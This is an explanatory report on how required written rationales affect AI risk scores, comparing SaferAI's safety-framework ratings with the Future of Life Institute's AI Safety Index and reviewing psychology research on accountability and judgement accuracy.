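# Written evidence for AI risk scores: how required rationales affect assessors and reviewers

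## Risk scores, written rationales and audit trails

A risk score is a number, grade or level that states how risky an AI system is, or how well a company manages the risks of the systems it builds. Nonprofit organisations publish risk scores for AI companies, and some companies rate their own models against risk thresholds before release. The person, panel or AI model that assigns the score is the assessor. Some scoring schemes require the assessor to write a rationale, which gives the evidence for each score and explains why that evidence leads to it. Writing the rationale can take far more work than assigning the score, which is a reason to examine what benefits it brings.

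### One score, with and without its rationale

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers. A safety framework is a document describing how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Amazon 25% on the criterion "Risks from literature and taxonomies are well covered".

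On its own, that number lets a reader do little more than rank Amazon against other companies. The reader cannot tell which risks the assessor found missing or which document the assessor read. Headline grades have the same limit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic an overall C+ (2.66) and xAI an F (0.65). A reader who sees only the F and thinks xAI deserved a D cannot tell which of the assessor's judgments to dispute.

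SaferAI also published its rationale for the 25%. According to the assessor, Amazon's framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. The assessor says it omits other risks that the literature often cites, including nuclear, radiological, persuasion and loss of control. The assessor then quotes the framework and gives a page number.

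A reader can check this against page 2 of Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, where the first threshold is headed "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Weapons Proliferation". Two of the four supposedly omitted risks are named in that heading and covered by the abbreviation the assessor used one sentence earlier. Persuasion is absent. Loss of control is arguable, because Amazon has a threshold for autonomous AI research, which SaferAI elsewhere treats as an example of a loss-of-control risk.

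A careful assessor might still give Amazon 25%, or might prefer 50%. SaferAI also looks for an effort to break loss of control down into parts such as deception and autonomous replication, and gives further credit for citing the literature behind the choice of risks. Amazon does neither. The choice has little effect on the total, because the criterion carries 5% of the overall weight and a move to 50% would add only 1.25 percentage points to Amazon's 18%. The written rationale let the reader find a factual error in a few minutes, without asking SaferAI anything. Two further researchers had already reviewed every score, partly to check that the rationales were sound, and missed the error.

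### Rubrics, anchors and audit trails

A reviewer is anyone who checks a score after the assessor has given it, usually against a rubric, the written rules for what each score means. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposes seven criteria, 21 indicators that make the criteria concrete, and grades from A to F. SaferAI's rubric has a checklist for each of 65 criteria and one seven-level scale for all of them (0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%).

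An anchor describes what earns a particular score. SaferAI's anchor for 25% is "partially addressed with limited information", and for 50% it is "moderately addressed with decent information". Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary between these two is not always sharp, so a rationale's explanation of how the evidence leads to the score is as important as the evidence itself. The assessor who scored Amazon used the lower anchor's words, "partially addressed", and listed what was missing, but did not explain why the gaps warranted 25% rather than 50%.

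An audit trail is the dated record of evidence, scores, rationales, reviews and changes that lets an outsider retrace a score. A rationale covers one score at one moment, while the trail also shows how the score was reached and whether it changed. A discrepancy in SaferAI's paper illustrates the difference. Its "peer ceiling", the total a company would reach by matching the best score any company got on every criterion, is 54% in the abstract and 51% in the results section. An audit trail could show how the two figures came to differ.

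SaferAI published its criterion scores and weights, so a reader can trace the discrepancy to one of the four dimensions, risk analysis and evaluation. The ceiling for that dimension is 39% in one table and 28% in another. Recalculating from the criteria gives 39%. The 28% equals OpenAI's score on that dimension, the highest of any single company, so perhaps someone entered it in place of the ceiling. This is a guess that a dated log of changes could confirm or rule out.

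### What a rationale is for

Requiring written rationales can serve three purposes. It can change how assessors think, because they have to find a passage before they can quote it, and read both anchors before they can justify 25% rather than 50%. It can let reviewers check the score, as with Amazon. It can also leave a record for later readers. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that they assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and that version 3 came out after their assessment closed, so later readers know that Anthropic's 34% does not describe the newer policy.

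A written rationale can improve the assessor's judgement, let a reviewer check the score, and leave a record for later readers, but it can easily do one of these without the others. If an assessor makes careful notes before scoring and then deletes them, the notes may well have improved the score, but no reviewer will see them. An assessor who fixes the score on Monday and adds exact quotations and page numbers on Friday gives the reviewer everything needed for a check, but the writing came too late to affect the judgement. A dated rationale that reads "based on our overall impression of the company's public materials" leaves a record that nobody can test. If an assessor overwrites a good rationale after the company updates its framework, the original helps only those who reviewed the score before the change.

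Evidence that rationales do one job is therefore weak evidence that they do another. For example, a finding that reviewers catch more errors when they have rationales does not show whether assessors made fewer errors. Psychologists have tested the effect on assessors directly, mostly with judgements unrelated to AI.

### Evidence that supports a score and evidence that produced it

An assessor who thinks Amazon does little about AI safety might settle on 25% before opening the framework. The rubric requires a quotation, so the assessor searches the document, finds the list of thresholds and notes that persuasion is missing. A second assessor who reads the framework first, notices the same gap and chooses 25% because of it could write an identical rationale.

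Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief for those reasons. Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* introduces the distinction with two jurors who have followed a murder trial closely and have good reason to think the defendant guilty. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. His guilt is propositionally justified for both jurors, since both have good reasons to believe it. Only Miss Knowit's belief is also doxastically justified, because she bases it on those reasons.

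Miss Not lacks the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines this as the relation that holds between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason. If we treat "Amazon deserves 25% here" as the belief, both assessors have evidence that supports it (assuming it does support 25%), but only the second assessor bases the score on that evidence.

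Philosophers disagree about what basing requires, and their answers suggest different ways to test for it:

- On causal accounts, the reason must produce or sustain the belief. The quotation did not produce the first assessor's score. It could come to sustain it, however. Some causal accounts allow a person to acquire a belief first and base it on a good reason later, so finding the quotation second is not damning in itself.
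- On the dispositional account, as Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes it, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. This one translates directly into a question for assessors. If Amazon added a threshold for persuasion tomorrow, would the score go up, or would the assessor go looking for another gap?
- On doxastic accounts, it can be enough that the person takes the reason to be a good one. The first assessor might pass this test simply by believing, sincerely, that the quotation fits.
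- A fourth kind of account, which Bondy also lists, turns on what people would say in defence of their beliefs. A rationale is exactly such a defence, so on this view it would come close to guaranteeing its own basis.

The closest case in the literature to the reputation-first assessor is Keith Lehrer's from 1971. Because of a card reading, a lawyer believes that a client is innocent of the last of eight murders. The lawyer then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated but correct argument for the client's innocence. Everyone, including the lawyer, badly wants a single culprit for all eight murders, and the argument alone could never have overcome that wish. The lawyer keeps the belief only because of faith in the cards. Lehrer held that the argument nonetheless gives the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because it seems wrong to call a belief justified if the cards alone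 sustain it.

Whoever is right about knowledge, Goldman's worry seems more relevant to scoring. A card reading that happens to be right about one client gives no reason to trust the next reading, and scoring by reputation has a milder form of the same problem. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks alone and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta had made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. An assessor who relied on reputation would probably have scored Google DeepMind well above Meta, and could have found a quotation to support that score.

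A score can be based on the right evidence and still be unjustified. Turri adds two more jurors, who both know that the defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim, was seen at the scene by several people and left fingerprints on the weapon. Both conclude from these facts that he is guilty, but Miss Improper thinks the facts point to guilt because she read it in her tea leaves. Her belief is unjustified because she reasons badly from good evidence. The Amazon rationale may be a mild real example, since the assessor went to the right passage, apparently relied on it, and misread it.

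The philosophers' accounts apply imperfectly to AI risk scores because they concern one person's beliefs. Members of a panel may back the same score for different reasons, so the score has no single basis, and it is unclear whether a score assigned by an AI model has a basis in this sense at all. Still, a reviewer who has the rationale and its sources can check whether the evidence supports the score. To learn whether the evidence produced the score, the reviewer needs other information, such as the order in which the assessor worked or what the assessor does when the evidence changes.

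### Accuracy, consistency and agreement

Accuracy, consistency and agreement are easily confused measures of scoring quality. Accuracy is how close scores come to a trusted reference answer. Many AI risk scores have no such answer; for example, nobody knows the true percentage of risks that Amazon covers. Narrower questions, such as whether a framework mentions radiological weapons, do have one. Consistency is whether one assessor gives the same item the same score on different occasions. Agreement is how often different assessors give the same item the same score.

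Raw agreement is flattering, because two people who guessed would match some of the time. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. Suppose two assessors each rate 100 AI systems as high or low risk, with these results:

| | B rates high | B rates low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rates high | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A rates low | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

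They agree on 80 systems, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each assessor rates half the systems high. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would say "high" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both would say "low" with the same probability, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

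A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa also depends on how the scores are spread. If the same two assessors had agreed on 75 low-risk and 5 high-risk systems and again split the other 20 evenly, observed agreement would still be 0.80, but kappa would fall to about 0.22. Two people who both say "low" most of the time will often match by chance. This matters for AI risk scores because they can bunch at one end. The median overall score in SaferAI's assessment, for example, was 18%.

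Unweighted kappa penalises all disagreements equally, which is often too harsh on a scale with more than two levels. Weighted kappa penalises disagreements more the further apart the two ratings are. On SaferAI's seven-level scale, ratings of 25% and 50% are one step apart, out of a possible six. This counts as 1/6 of a full disagreement with linear weights and 1/36 with squared weights. Ratings of 0% and 100% count as a full disagreement with either weighting.

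No version of kappa measures accuracy. Suppose a trusted reference answer exists for all 100 systems in the table above. On each of the 20 systems where the assessors disagree, exactly one assessor is right. On the other 80, both are right or both are wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 90%, with the same kappa of 0.60. Even with a perfect kappa of 1, both assessors could be wrong about every system.

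Shared error of this kind arises easily. Two assessors may trust the same claim by a developer, read an ambiguous checklist in the same way, or be swayed by the developer's reputation. Discussion can also produce it. SaferAI's researchers revised their scores until disagreements were minimal. This is a sensible way to make scores comparable across companies, but the revised scores are no longer independent readings of the evidence.

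## What AI governance assessments ask assessors to write

SaferAI asks its assessors for a rationale with every score, so a reader could check Amazon's score of 25%. The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, makes rationales optional. The two schemes overlap enough to compare because one part of the Index uses SaferAI's indicators to grade company safety frameworks.

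### From evidence to grade in the AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Each indicator covers a fairly narrow topic, such as whether outside experts can test a model before its release, or how good a company's whistleblowing policy is. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

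Staff at the Institute collect the evidence and arrange it in grading sheets that describe what each company does under each indicator, often with page references. For this edition they used information available by June 3, 2026, including answers from five of the nine companies to a 35-question survey.

Seven outside experts then assign the grades. The Institute calls them reviewers, but this report calls them assessors because they give the grades rather than check them. Each expert grades only the domains that match their expertise, and gives each company one letter per domain. The sheets describe the standard for each letter from A to F. In the safety frameworks domain, for example, a C is for a basic framework that "lacks clear thresholds or governance detail".

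The Institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so an expert may base the grade on just one of them. The Institute averages the experts' grades to get each domain's score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

Experts can write as much or as little as they like. The form reads "You can add brief justifications to your grades", and another optional box invites comments on the whole domain, including how the expert weighted the indicators. The report's summary says that reviewers "provided written justifications", and many evidently did, but experts did not have to explain any particular grade. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, and its report quotes the experts' comments without attribution, in roughly a page of text per domain.

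Readers therefore get plenty of evidence and clear grades, but little explanation of how one led to the other. The experts condense 333 combinations of company and indicator (nine companies, 37 indicators) into 54 domain grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published a framework and the anchor for an F begins "No credible framework". DeepSeek, which signed the same Chinese industry commitments and has no framework either, received an F.

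According to the report, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were marked up slightly for having dedicated safety teams. The grading sheet supports this for Z.ai, describing a team with at least ten technical staff, but Alibaba Cloud's entry in the same row is "Not applicable". The experts may have relied on evidence from another domain or on their own knowledge of the company, but a reader cannot tell which.

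The overall score is also hard to recalculate. Averaging OpenAI's six published domain grades gives 2.10, but the report gives its overall score as 2.28. The letter grades probably round down the underlying domain scores, which the report doesn't print. The report also gives OpenAI an overall C in the main table and a C+ in the text of the results section. The C matches the score, since both places give 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3.

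### From evidence to score at SaferAI

SaferAI's assessment is narrower but more detailed. Its assessors read only the safety frameworks and score twelve companies on 65 criteria, which makes 780 pairs of company and criterion. For each pair, Stelling and colleagues publish a score, quotations from the framework, reasoning about whether the quotations satisfy the criterion, and suggestions for improvement.

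The work went as follows:

1. One researcher gave first scores for three of the four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment (the measures that keep risk down, such as security and safeguards against misuse).
2. A second researcher gave first scores for the fourth dimension, risk governance.
3. The two researchers who missed the Amazon error reviewed every score, partly to see whether the team had treated companies consistently.
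4. SaferAI combined the scores using published weights. The four dimensions count equally, and the criteria within them count according to how important SaferAI thinks they are.

Every SaferAI score therefore starts from one person's reading, whereas an Index grade can average several. SaferAI's assessors also use their judgment to set weights, but they set them once for all companies and publish them.

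The assessment took considerable work. The team read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words about them, or about 130 words per score. That includes the suggestions for improvement, so the rationales themselves are shorter, with room for a quotation and a few sentences but hardly for a careful comparison with the adjacent scores. Stelling and colleagues do not say how many hours this took, but if a first scorer needed 20 minutes per pair, the first pass alone would take 260 hours.

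The paper names three limits, and the rationales only help much with the first, which is that the scores involve subjective judgement. A reader who has the quotation and the reasoning can disagree with a specific reading. The other two limits are that a company may not do what its framework says and that a commitment may be a poor one, and a quotation cannot show either. For example, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports them. A company can also earn credit for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

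The Index shares the first of these problems. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Published reasoning is more useful for detecting bias. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its safety framework and then ranked that framework third of twelve, at 24%. A reader who suspects bias can compare G42's 65 entries with those for a company that SaferAI did not help. The Index guards against bias by choosing experts without conflicts of interest. That may well work, but readers have to trust the Institute's choice because they cannot inspect any individual expert's grades.

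### Has SaferAI changed its method?

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company had published, including research papers and model cards. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of that system, describes grades out of 5. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on a new round, SaferAI was scoring only companies' frameworks, on 65 criteria from 0 to 100%. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope because frameworks are formal commitments, while a research paper may describe something a company did once and then dropped. They also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish a lot.

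According to the paper, SaferAI keeps its method fixed over time so that readers can track companies. This policy can only apply to the newer system. The Future of Life Institute lists SaferAI's ratings as last updated in July 2026. If SaferAI kept to its policy, readers can compare those ratings directly with the scores in the paper.

Even with a fixed method, however, some score changes are hard to explain. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet that uses SaferAI's criteria, gave Meta 33% on risk identification and Google DeepMind 17%. SaferAI's later paper gave them 23% and 22%. Google DeepMind's score probably rose because the company added new risk areas to its framework. It is less clear why Meta's fell. Meta might have changed its text, or an assessor might have read similar text more strictly. Someone with both sets of rationales could compare them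 to find out which happened.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

AI Lab Watch placed Meta far below Google DeepMind, while SaferAI placed Meta one point above. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to scope. Other assessments count things like safety research and model cards, and a company can do well on those while promising little in its framework.

SaferAI also gives less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", arguing that outsiders cannot hold a company to the former. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Someone who thinks this penalty is too harsh can find the affected entries, raise the scores and recalculate the total. That would be reasonable, since the paper accepts that flexible wording may be pragmatic while the technical questions remain open.

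The dimension scores show how fragile the ranking is:

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% |
| Overall, equal weights | 21% | 20% |

Google DeepMind is well ahead on risk treatment and behind on every other dimension. If a reader thinks security and safeguards matter most, and gives risk treatment 40% of the weight and the other dimensions 20% each, Google DeepMind leads by 21.6% to 21.0%. A one-step change on a single criterion, like the one considered for Amazon, could also change the order, because it would add slightly more than the gap.

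SaferAI partly attributes Meta's overall lead to the company's commitments to monitor models after release. But monitoring is part of risk treatment, where the table shows Meta trailing by seven points. The lead must come from other categories, mostly risk analysis and governance.

Scope doesn't seem to explain the whole disagreement either. In its Winter 2025 Index, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ for safety frameworks alone. SaferAI ranked the two companies in the opposite order on much the same subject. By Summer 2026, after Meta had published a new version of its framework, the Institute's grades were C for Google DeepMind and C- for Meta.

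In their comments in the Summer 2026 edition, the experts credit Google DeepMind with a sound mapping of security levels. They praise Meta's threat modelling (working out how a model could lead to harm) but find its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. This resembles SaferAI's pattern, in which Meta does better on modelling risks and Google DeepMind on treating them. One possible explanation is that the experts cared more about treatment. That idea could be tested on SaferAI's scores with one line of arithmetic, but not on the Index, which has no recorded weights.

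### Should experts have to explain each grade?

Leaving experts free to judge helps because a company can satisfy a checklist by having a process, and it often takes an expert to see that the process is weak. SaferAI's criteria give credit for committing to a third-party audit, and Stelling and colleagues admit that a company could earn that credit with auditors who lack expertise or independence. The Index's experts can mark such a company down. The report notes, for instance, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers, which limits the testers' independence.

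Experts can also reject the assumptions behind an indicator. One argued that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a primary safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". An assessor who was counting publications could not have recorded that objection.

Fixed weights, such as SaferAI's equal weights for its four dimensions, are also a judgement. Equal weights are easy to understand, but nothing shows that they match how much each dimension reduces risk. An expert who has to justify every grade might stick to points that are easy to document and leave out the ones that matter. Confidentiality may help as well, if experts would otherwise hesitate to criticise companies that fund research in their field.

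Readers cannot tell good discretion from inconsistency. The Summer 2026 Index added an indicator on military use of AI, and the Institute collected evidence on it for the companies it grades. According to the report, the experts "weighed this explicitly only for Anthropic", which they criticised for "questionable military engagements". Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were actively seeking defence work. The experts may have counted this against the other companies without writing it down, or they may have ignored it, and the published grades are compatible with either.

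Missing evidence causes a similar problem. On governance, some experts found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. These are different ways to interpret missing evidence, and averaging the grades hides the difference. An average of C could come from experts who all chose C or from a panel split between B and D. Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders cannot calculate kappa or any other measure of agreement.

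Grades are also hard to compare across editions. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions. In the same period, the Future of Life Institute added two indicators and a panel member, and each expert could still change how they weighted the other indicators. The lower grade may reflect worse performance by OpenAI or changes in the assessment. The Institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between experts' discretion over weights and full consistency.

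The arguments for discretion seem strong enough to justify letting experts choose the weights, but not to justify making the reasons optional. An expert who graded every company in every domain and wrote 130 words per grade would produce about 7,000 words. That is a lot to ask of a volunteer or a busy professor, though far less than SaferAI's 100,000. Requiring experts to fill in the existing box for notes on weighting would take less work. Two sentences per domain explaining which indicators decided the grades would have cleared up the question about military use, and the Institute could publish them without names.

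### When the law requires reasons

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute assess other organisations and choose how much to explain, but some laws and codes require an organisation to explain its judgement of its own system.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the most from companies that build the most capable models. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, on how they identified, analysed and mitigated a model's risks and why they proceeded with its development. They must update the report if they have grounds to doubt their case for accepting the risks. They must also keep internal records of key risk decisions and the justifications for their safety practices for at least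 ten years.

This is close to a required rationale for the judgement that a risk is acceptable, but its main audience is a regulator. The AI Office can ask to see the internal records, while a member of the public who doubts the company's judgement may have access to much less information.

American state laws put more weight on publication. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A summary can report a conclusion without much of the reasoning, so these summaries may be closer to the Index's short comments than to SaferAI's entries. The laws require more when a developer makes a material change to its safety framework, which it must publish within 30 days and justify.

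The EU AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and normally treats systems for those uses as high-risk. Under Article 6(4) of the original 2024 text, which predates the Digital Omnibus amendments, a provider that concludes its system is an exception must document that assessment before putting the system on the market, and give the documentation to national authorities on request.

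The duty under this article applies only to providers that claim the exception, not to those that accept the high-risk label. This seems sensible, because the label brings extra obligations that providers have a motive to avoid. As a result, the written record will mostly contain arguments for low classifications, made by the providers that benefit from them.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment removes much of the assessor's discretion over the impact level. A federal department that wants to automate administrative decisions fills in a questionnaire about the system, its data and its likely effects. The answers carry points, and the total determines an impact level from I to IV, with stricter safeguards at higher levels, so the department does not need to argue for level II over level III. A reviewer who doubts the level has to look for a wrong answer or object to how the answers are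 scored.

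## Does having to justify a judgement make it more accurate?

Psychologists have studied this question as accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify a judgement to somebody else. Under process accountability, people expect to explain how they reached a judgement, whereas under outcome accountability, they expect others to judge them by whether it proved right. A required rationale mostly creates process accountability. SaferAI's assessors have to show why the evidence supports 25%, but nobody will later reveal the true figure.

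Most of the experiments vary whether participants expect to have to explain their judgements, not whether they write a rationale. Typically the experimenter tells some participants that an interviewer will ask about their judgements, and tells the rest that their answers are anonymous. The results therefore apply better to assessors who expect questions about their rationales than to those who expect nobody to read them.

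### How expecting questions could help

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran many of the early experiments, assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. People who know what their audience thinks can simply agree with it, but those who don't know have to prepare for objections from any direction. The easiest way to do that is to look for the objections first, which Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, call "preemptive self-criticism". People who don't know their audience's view therefore examine the evidence more carefully and pay particular attention to whatever does not fit.

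For example, an assessor who leans towards 25% for the Amazon score might expect questions from a reader who could think it too low or too high. The assessor then has a reason to reread the framework before listing radiological and nuclear risks as missing.

In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, 72 students acted as jurors and read evidence about a murder suspect. Students who expected to justify their verdict remembered more of the evidence. They also avoided the primacy effect, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one reads first.

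Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the field in 1999, in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thinking if people learn about it before they form an opinion, and if the audience:

- has views that they don't know
- wants an accurate judgement
- cares about how they reached the judgement more than about a particular result
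- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Few workplaces meet all of these conditions. In the same interview, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

### Experiments in which accuracy improved

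Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, gave participants a real person's answers to 16 items from a personality questionnaire, then asked them to predict that person's answers to other items, so every prediction could be checked. One group learned before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions, a second learned this only after reading them, and a third did not have to justify anything.

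The group that knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions made more accurate ones, and their confidence was a better guide to their accuracy. The group that found out after reading the evidence did no better than the group with nothing to justify. This suggests that the benefit came from reading the evidence differently, and that thinking up reasons afterwards added little. If the same is true of AI risk scores, an organisation that waits until assessors have read the evidence before telling them to write a rationale should not expect better scores.

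Robert Ashton's 1992 experiment is closer to risk scoring, because its participants were auditors rating bonds, and a bond rating is a risk score for a borrower. Auditors who had to justify their ratings became more accurate, more consistent with themselves and more likely to agree with each other. These measures can move separately, but they might rise together because an auditor who has to explain how much debt matters compared with profit will probably weigh them similarly for every bond. Consistent weighting removes random variation that would otherwise push a rating away from the right answer, the auditor's own earlier ratings and other auditors' ratings.

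But bonds are easier to rate than AI companies. Auditors know which financial figures matter, and a rating agency's published rating can serve as the reference answer. Someone assessing AI companies who weighs the evidence the same way every time may become more consistent without becoming more accurate, because nobody knows the right weights.

Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, tested 247 undergraduates in two sessions over two weeks. The students worked through a simulated pile of office paperwork, watched a videotaped simulation and rated job performance. Those who had to justify their ratings gave more accurate ones. They had to condense a lot of varied behaviour into a few ratings, as an expert does when grading a company for the AI Safety Index, but they had no professional reputation or earlier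 opinion to protect.

### Using more information, relevant or not

Accountable people tend to use more of the information in front of them. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and J. Frank Yates found that process accountability, where people are assessed on how they reach a judgement, had this effect, but that it helped only when the extra information was relevant. Outcome accountability, where people are assessed on the result, made judgements noisier. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without advice on how to hit.

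Tetlock and Boettger showed how badly irrelevant information can affect judgements. They asked students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also learned that Robert was cheerful, or that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. In a separate pretest, at least 80% of people had rated each of these facts as worthless for the prediction. Other participants received relevant extra facts, such as whether Robert found his courses interesting.

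The table gives the average distance, in grade points, between participants' predictions and 3.0, the figure they were told to use if they had no useful information.

| Information about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and relevant facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
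| Study hours and relevant facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Irrelevant facts moved both groups' judgements towards the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Their distance from the average shrank by about 45% for students who were not accountable and by about 82% for those who expected a taped interview. The same pattern appeared when other participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

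The last row shows that when more facts pointed the same way, accountable students made more extreme predictions than the others did. This counts against the explanation that they played safe by staying near the middle. They seem to have treated every fact as evidence. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, and another that his occasional sport showed high energy and therefore made good grades likely.

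All the participants, accountable or not, spent five minutes thinking about the evidence and writing down their thoughts before making a prediction. Writing therefore cannot explain the difference between the two groups.

Tetlock and Boettger also offer a more charitable explanation. People in ordinary conversation assume that what they are told is relevant, so students who expected to discuss their predictions with the researchers had good reason to use all the information the researchers had supplied. Experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index can likewise reasonably assume that all 37 indicators on their grading sheets matter, because the Future of Life Institute chose them. If a few indicators are much more informative about safety than the rest, making experts justify their grades could spread their attention more evenly and pull the grades towards the middle. Nobody has tested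 this on the Index. SaferAI's checklists should give some protection, because they specify which facts count towards each criterion.

### Experiments in which accuracy stayed the same

People can judge something by weighing its features or by recalling similar cases. A teacher might grade an essay by giving points for reasoning and style, or by comparing it with essays graded before. In 2011, Bart de Langhe and colleagues found that having to justify how they reached their judgements (process accountability) made people more accurate in a task suited to weighing features. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, asked whether it also makes people weigh features in tasks suited to recalling similar cases.

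In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how toxic bugs in drawings were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from features such as leg length and the number of spots. They practised by judging 25 drawings ten times each, and saw the correct answer after every judgement. One group also had to explain 20 of these 250 judgements, chosen at random, well enough for somebody else to reproduce them. Better explanations gave them a better chance of winning a €50 voucher.

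Everyone then judged new bugs, with an average error of 6.2 points for people who had written explanations and 5.5 for a control group. In a second experiment, with 110 people and a task suited to weighing features, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. People who wrote explanations did slightly worse in both experiments, but Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis favours no effect. The errors on new bugs in the first experiment were more than five times as likely assuming no difference between the groups as assuming a difference. People who wrote explanations were also no more likely to switch from recalling cases to weighing features.

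Explaining a judgement made people less sure of it. Immediately after writing an explanation, participants expected their answer to be roughly a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation further from the correct one than they did for other judgements.

This was a weak test of accountability in some respects. Participants explained only 8% of their practice judgements, always after making them, and they never met the person who would use the explanation. They also saw the correct answer after every practice judgement, which may have left little for explaining to add. AI risk assessors rarely see a correct answer, so they might gain more from explaining, or they might only get better at justifying wrong judgements.

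Ruscio (2000) studied 112 people making clinical predictions and found that accountability improved their confidence judgements under some conditions but had no relation to their accuracy. Accountability seems to affect confidence more reliably than it affects accuracy. Confidence also changed in Tetlock and Kim's experiment, and accountable students in Tetlock and Boettger's became less sure of their predictions. Lower confidence is an improvement if assessors are too sure of their scores, but some of the doubt in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment came from irrelevant facts about tennis and cheerfulness.

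### Ten months of forecasting

Laboratory sessions usually last about an hour and use problems whose answers the experimenter already knows. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on a study of 1,850 forecasters that ran for ten months, from August 2014 to June 2015. They could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June. They gave probabilities, and could write justifications and update both until the question closed.

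All of them took the same 90-minute training course, which taught methods such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues then assigned them at random to one of these conditions:

- Outcome-accountable forecasters received scores for accuracy alone.
- Process-accountable forecasters received scores for how they worked. Half of the score came from other trained forecasters, about 11 per justification, who rated how useful the reasoning was. The other half came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources.
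- Hybrid forecasters received both kinds of score, with equal weight.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability given to each possible answer and what happened (1 or 0) and adds up the squares. It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are certain and wrong. Saying 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 0.50. The scores below are for the average forecast of each group:

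| Accountability | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 |
| Hybrid | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |
| None (separate platform) | 0.41 |

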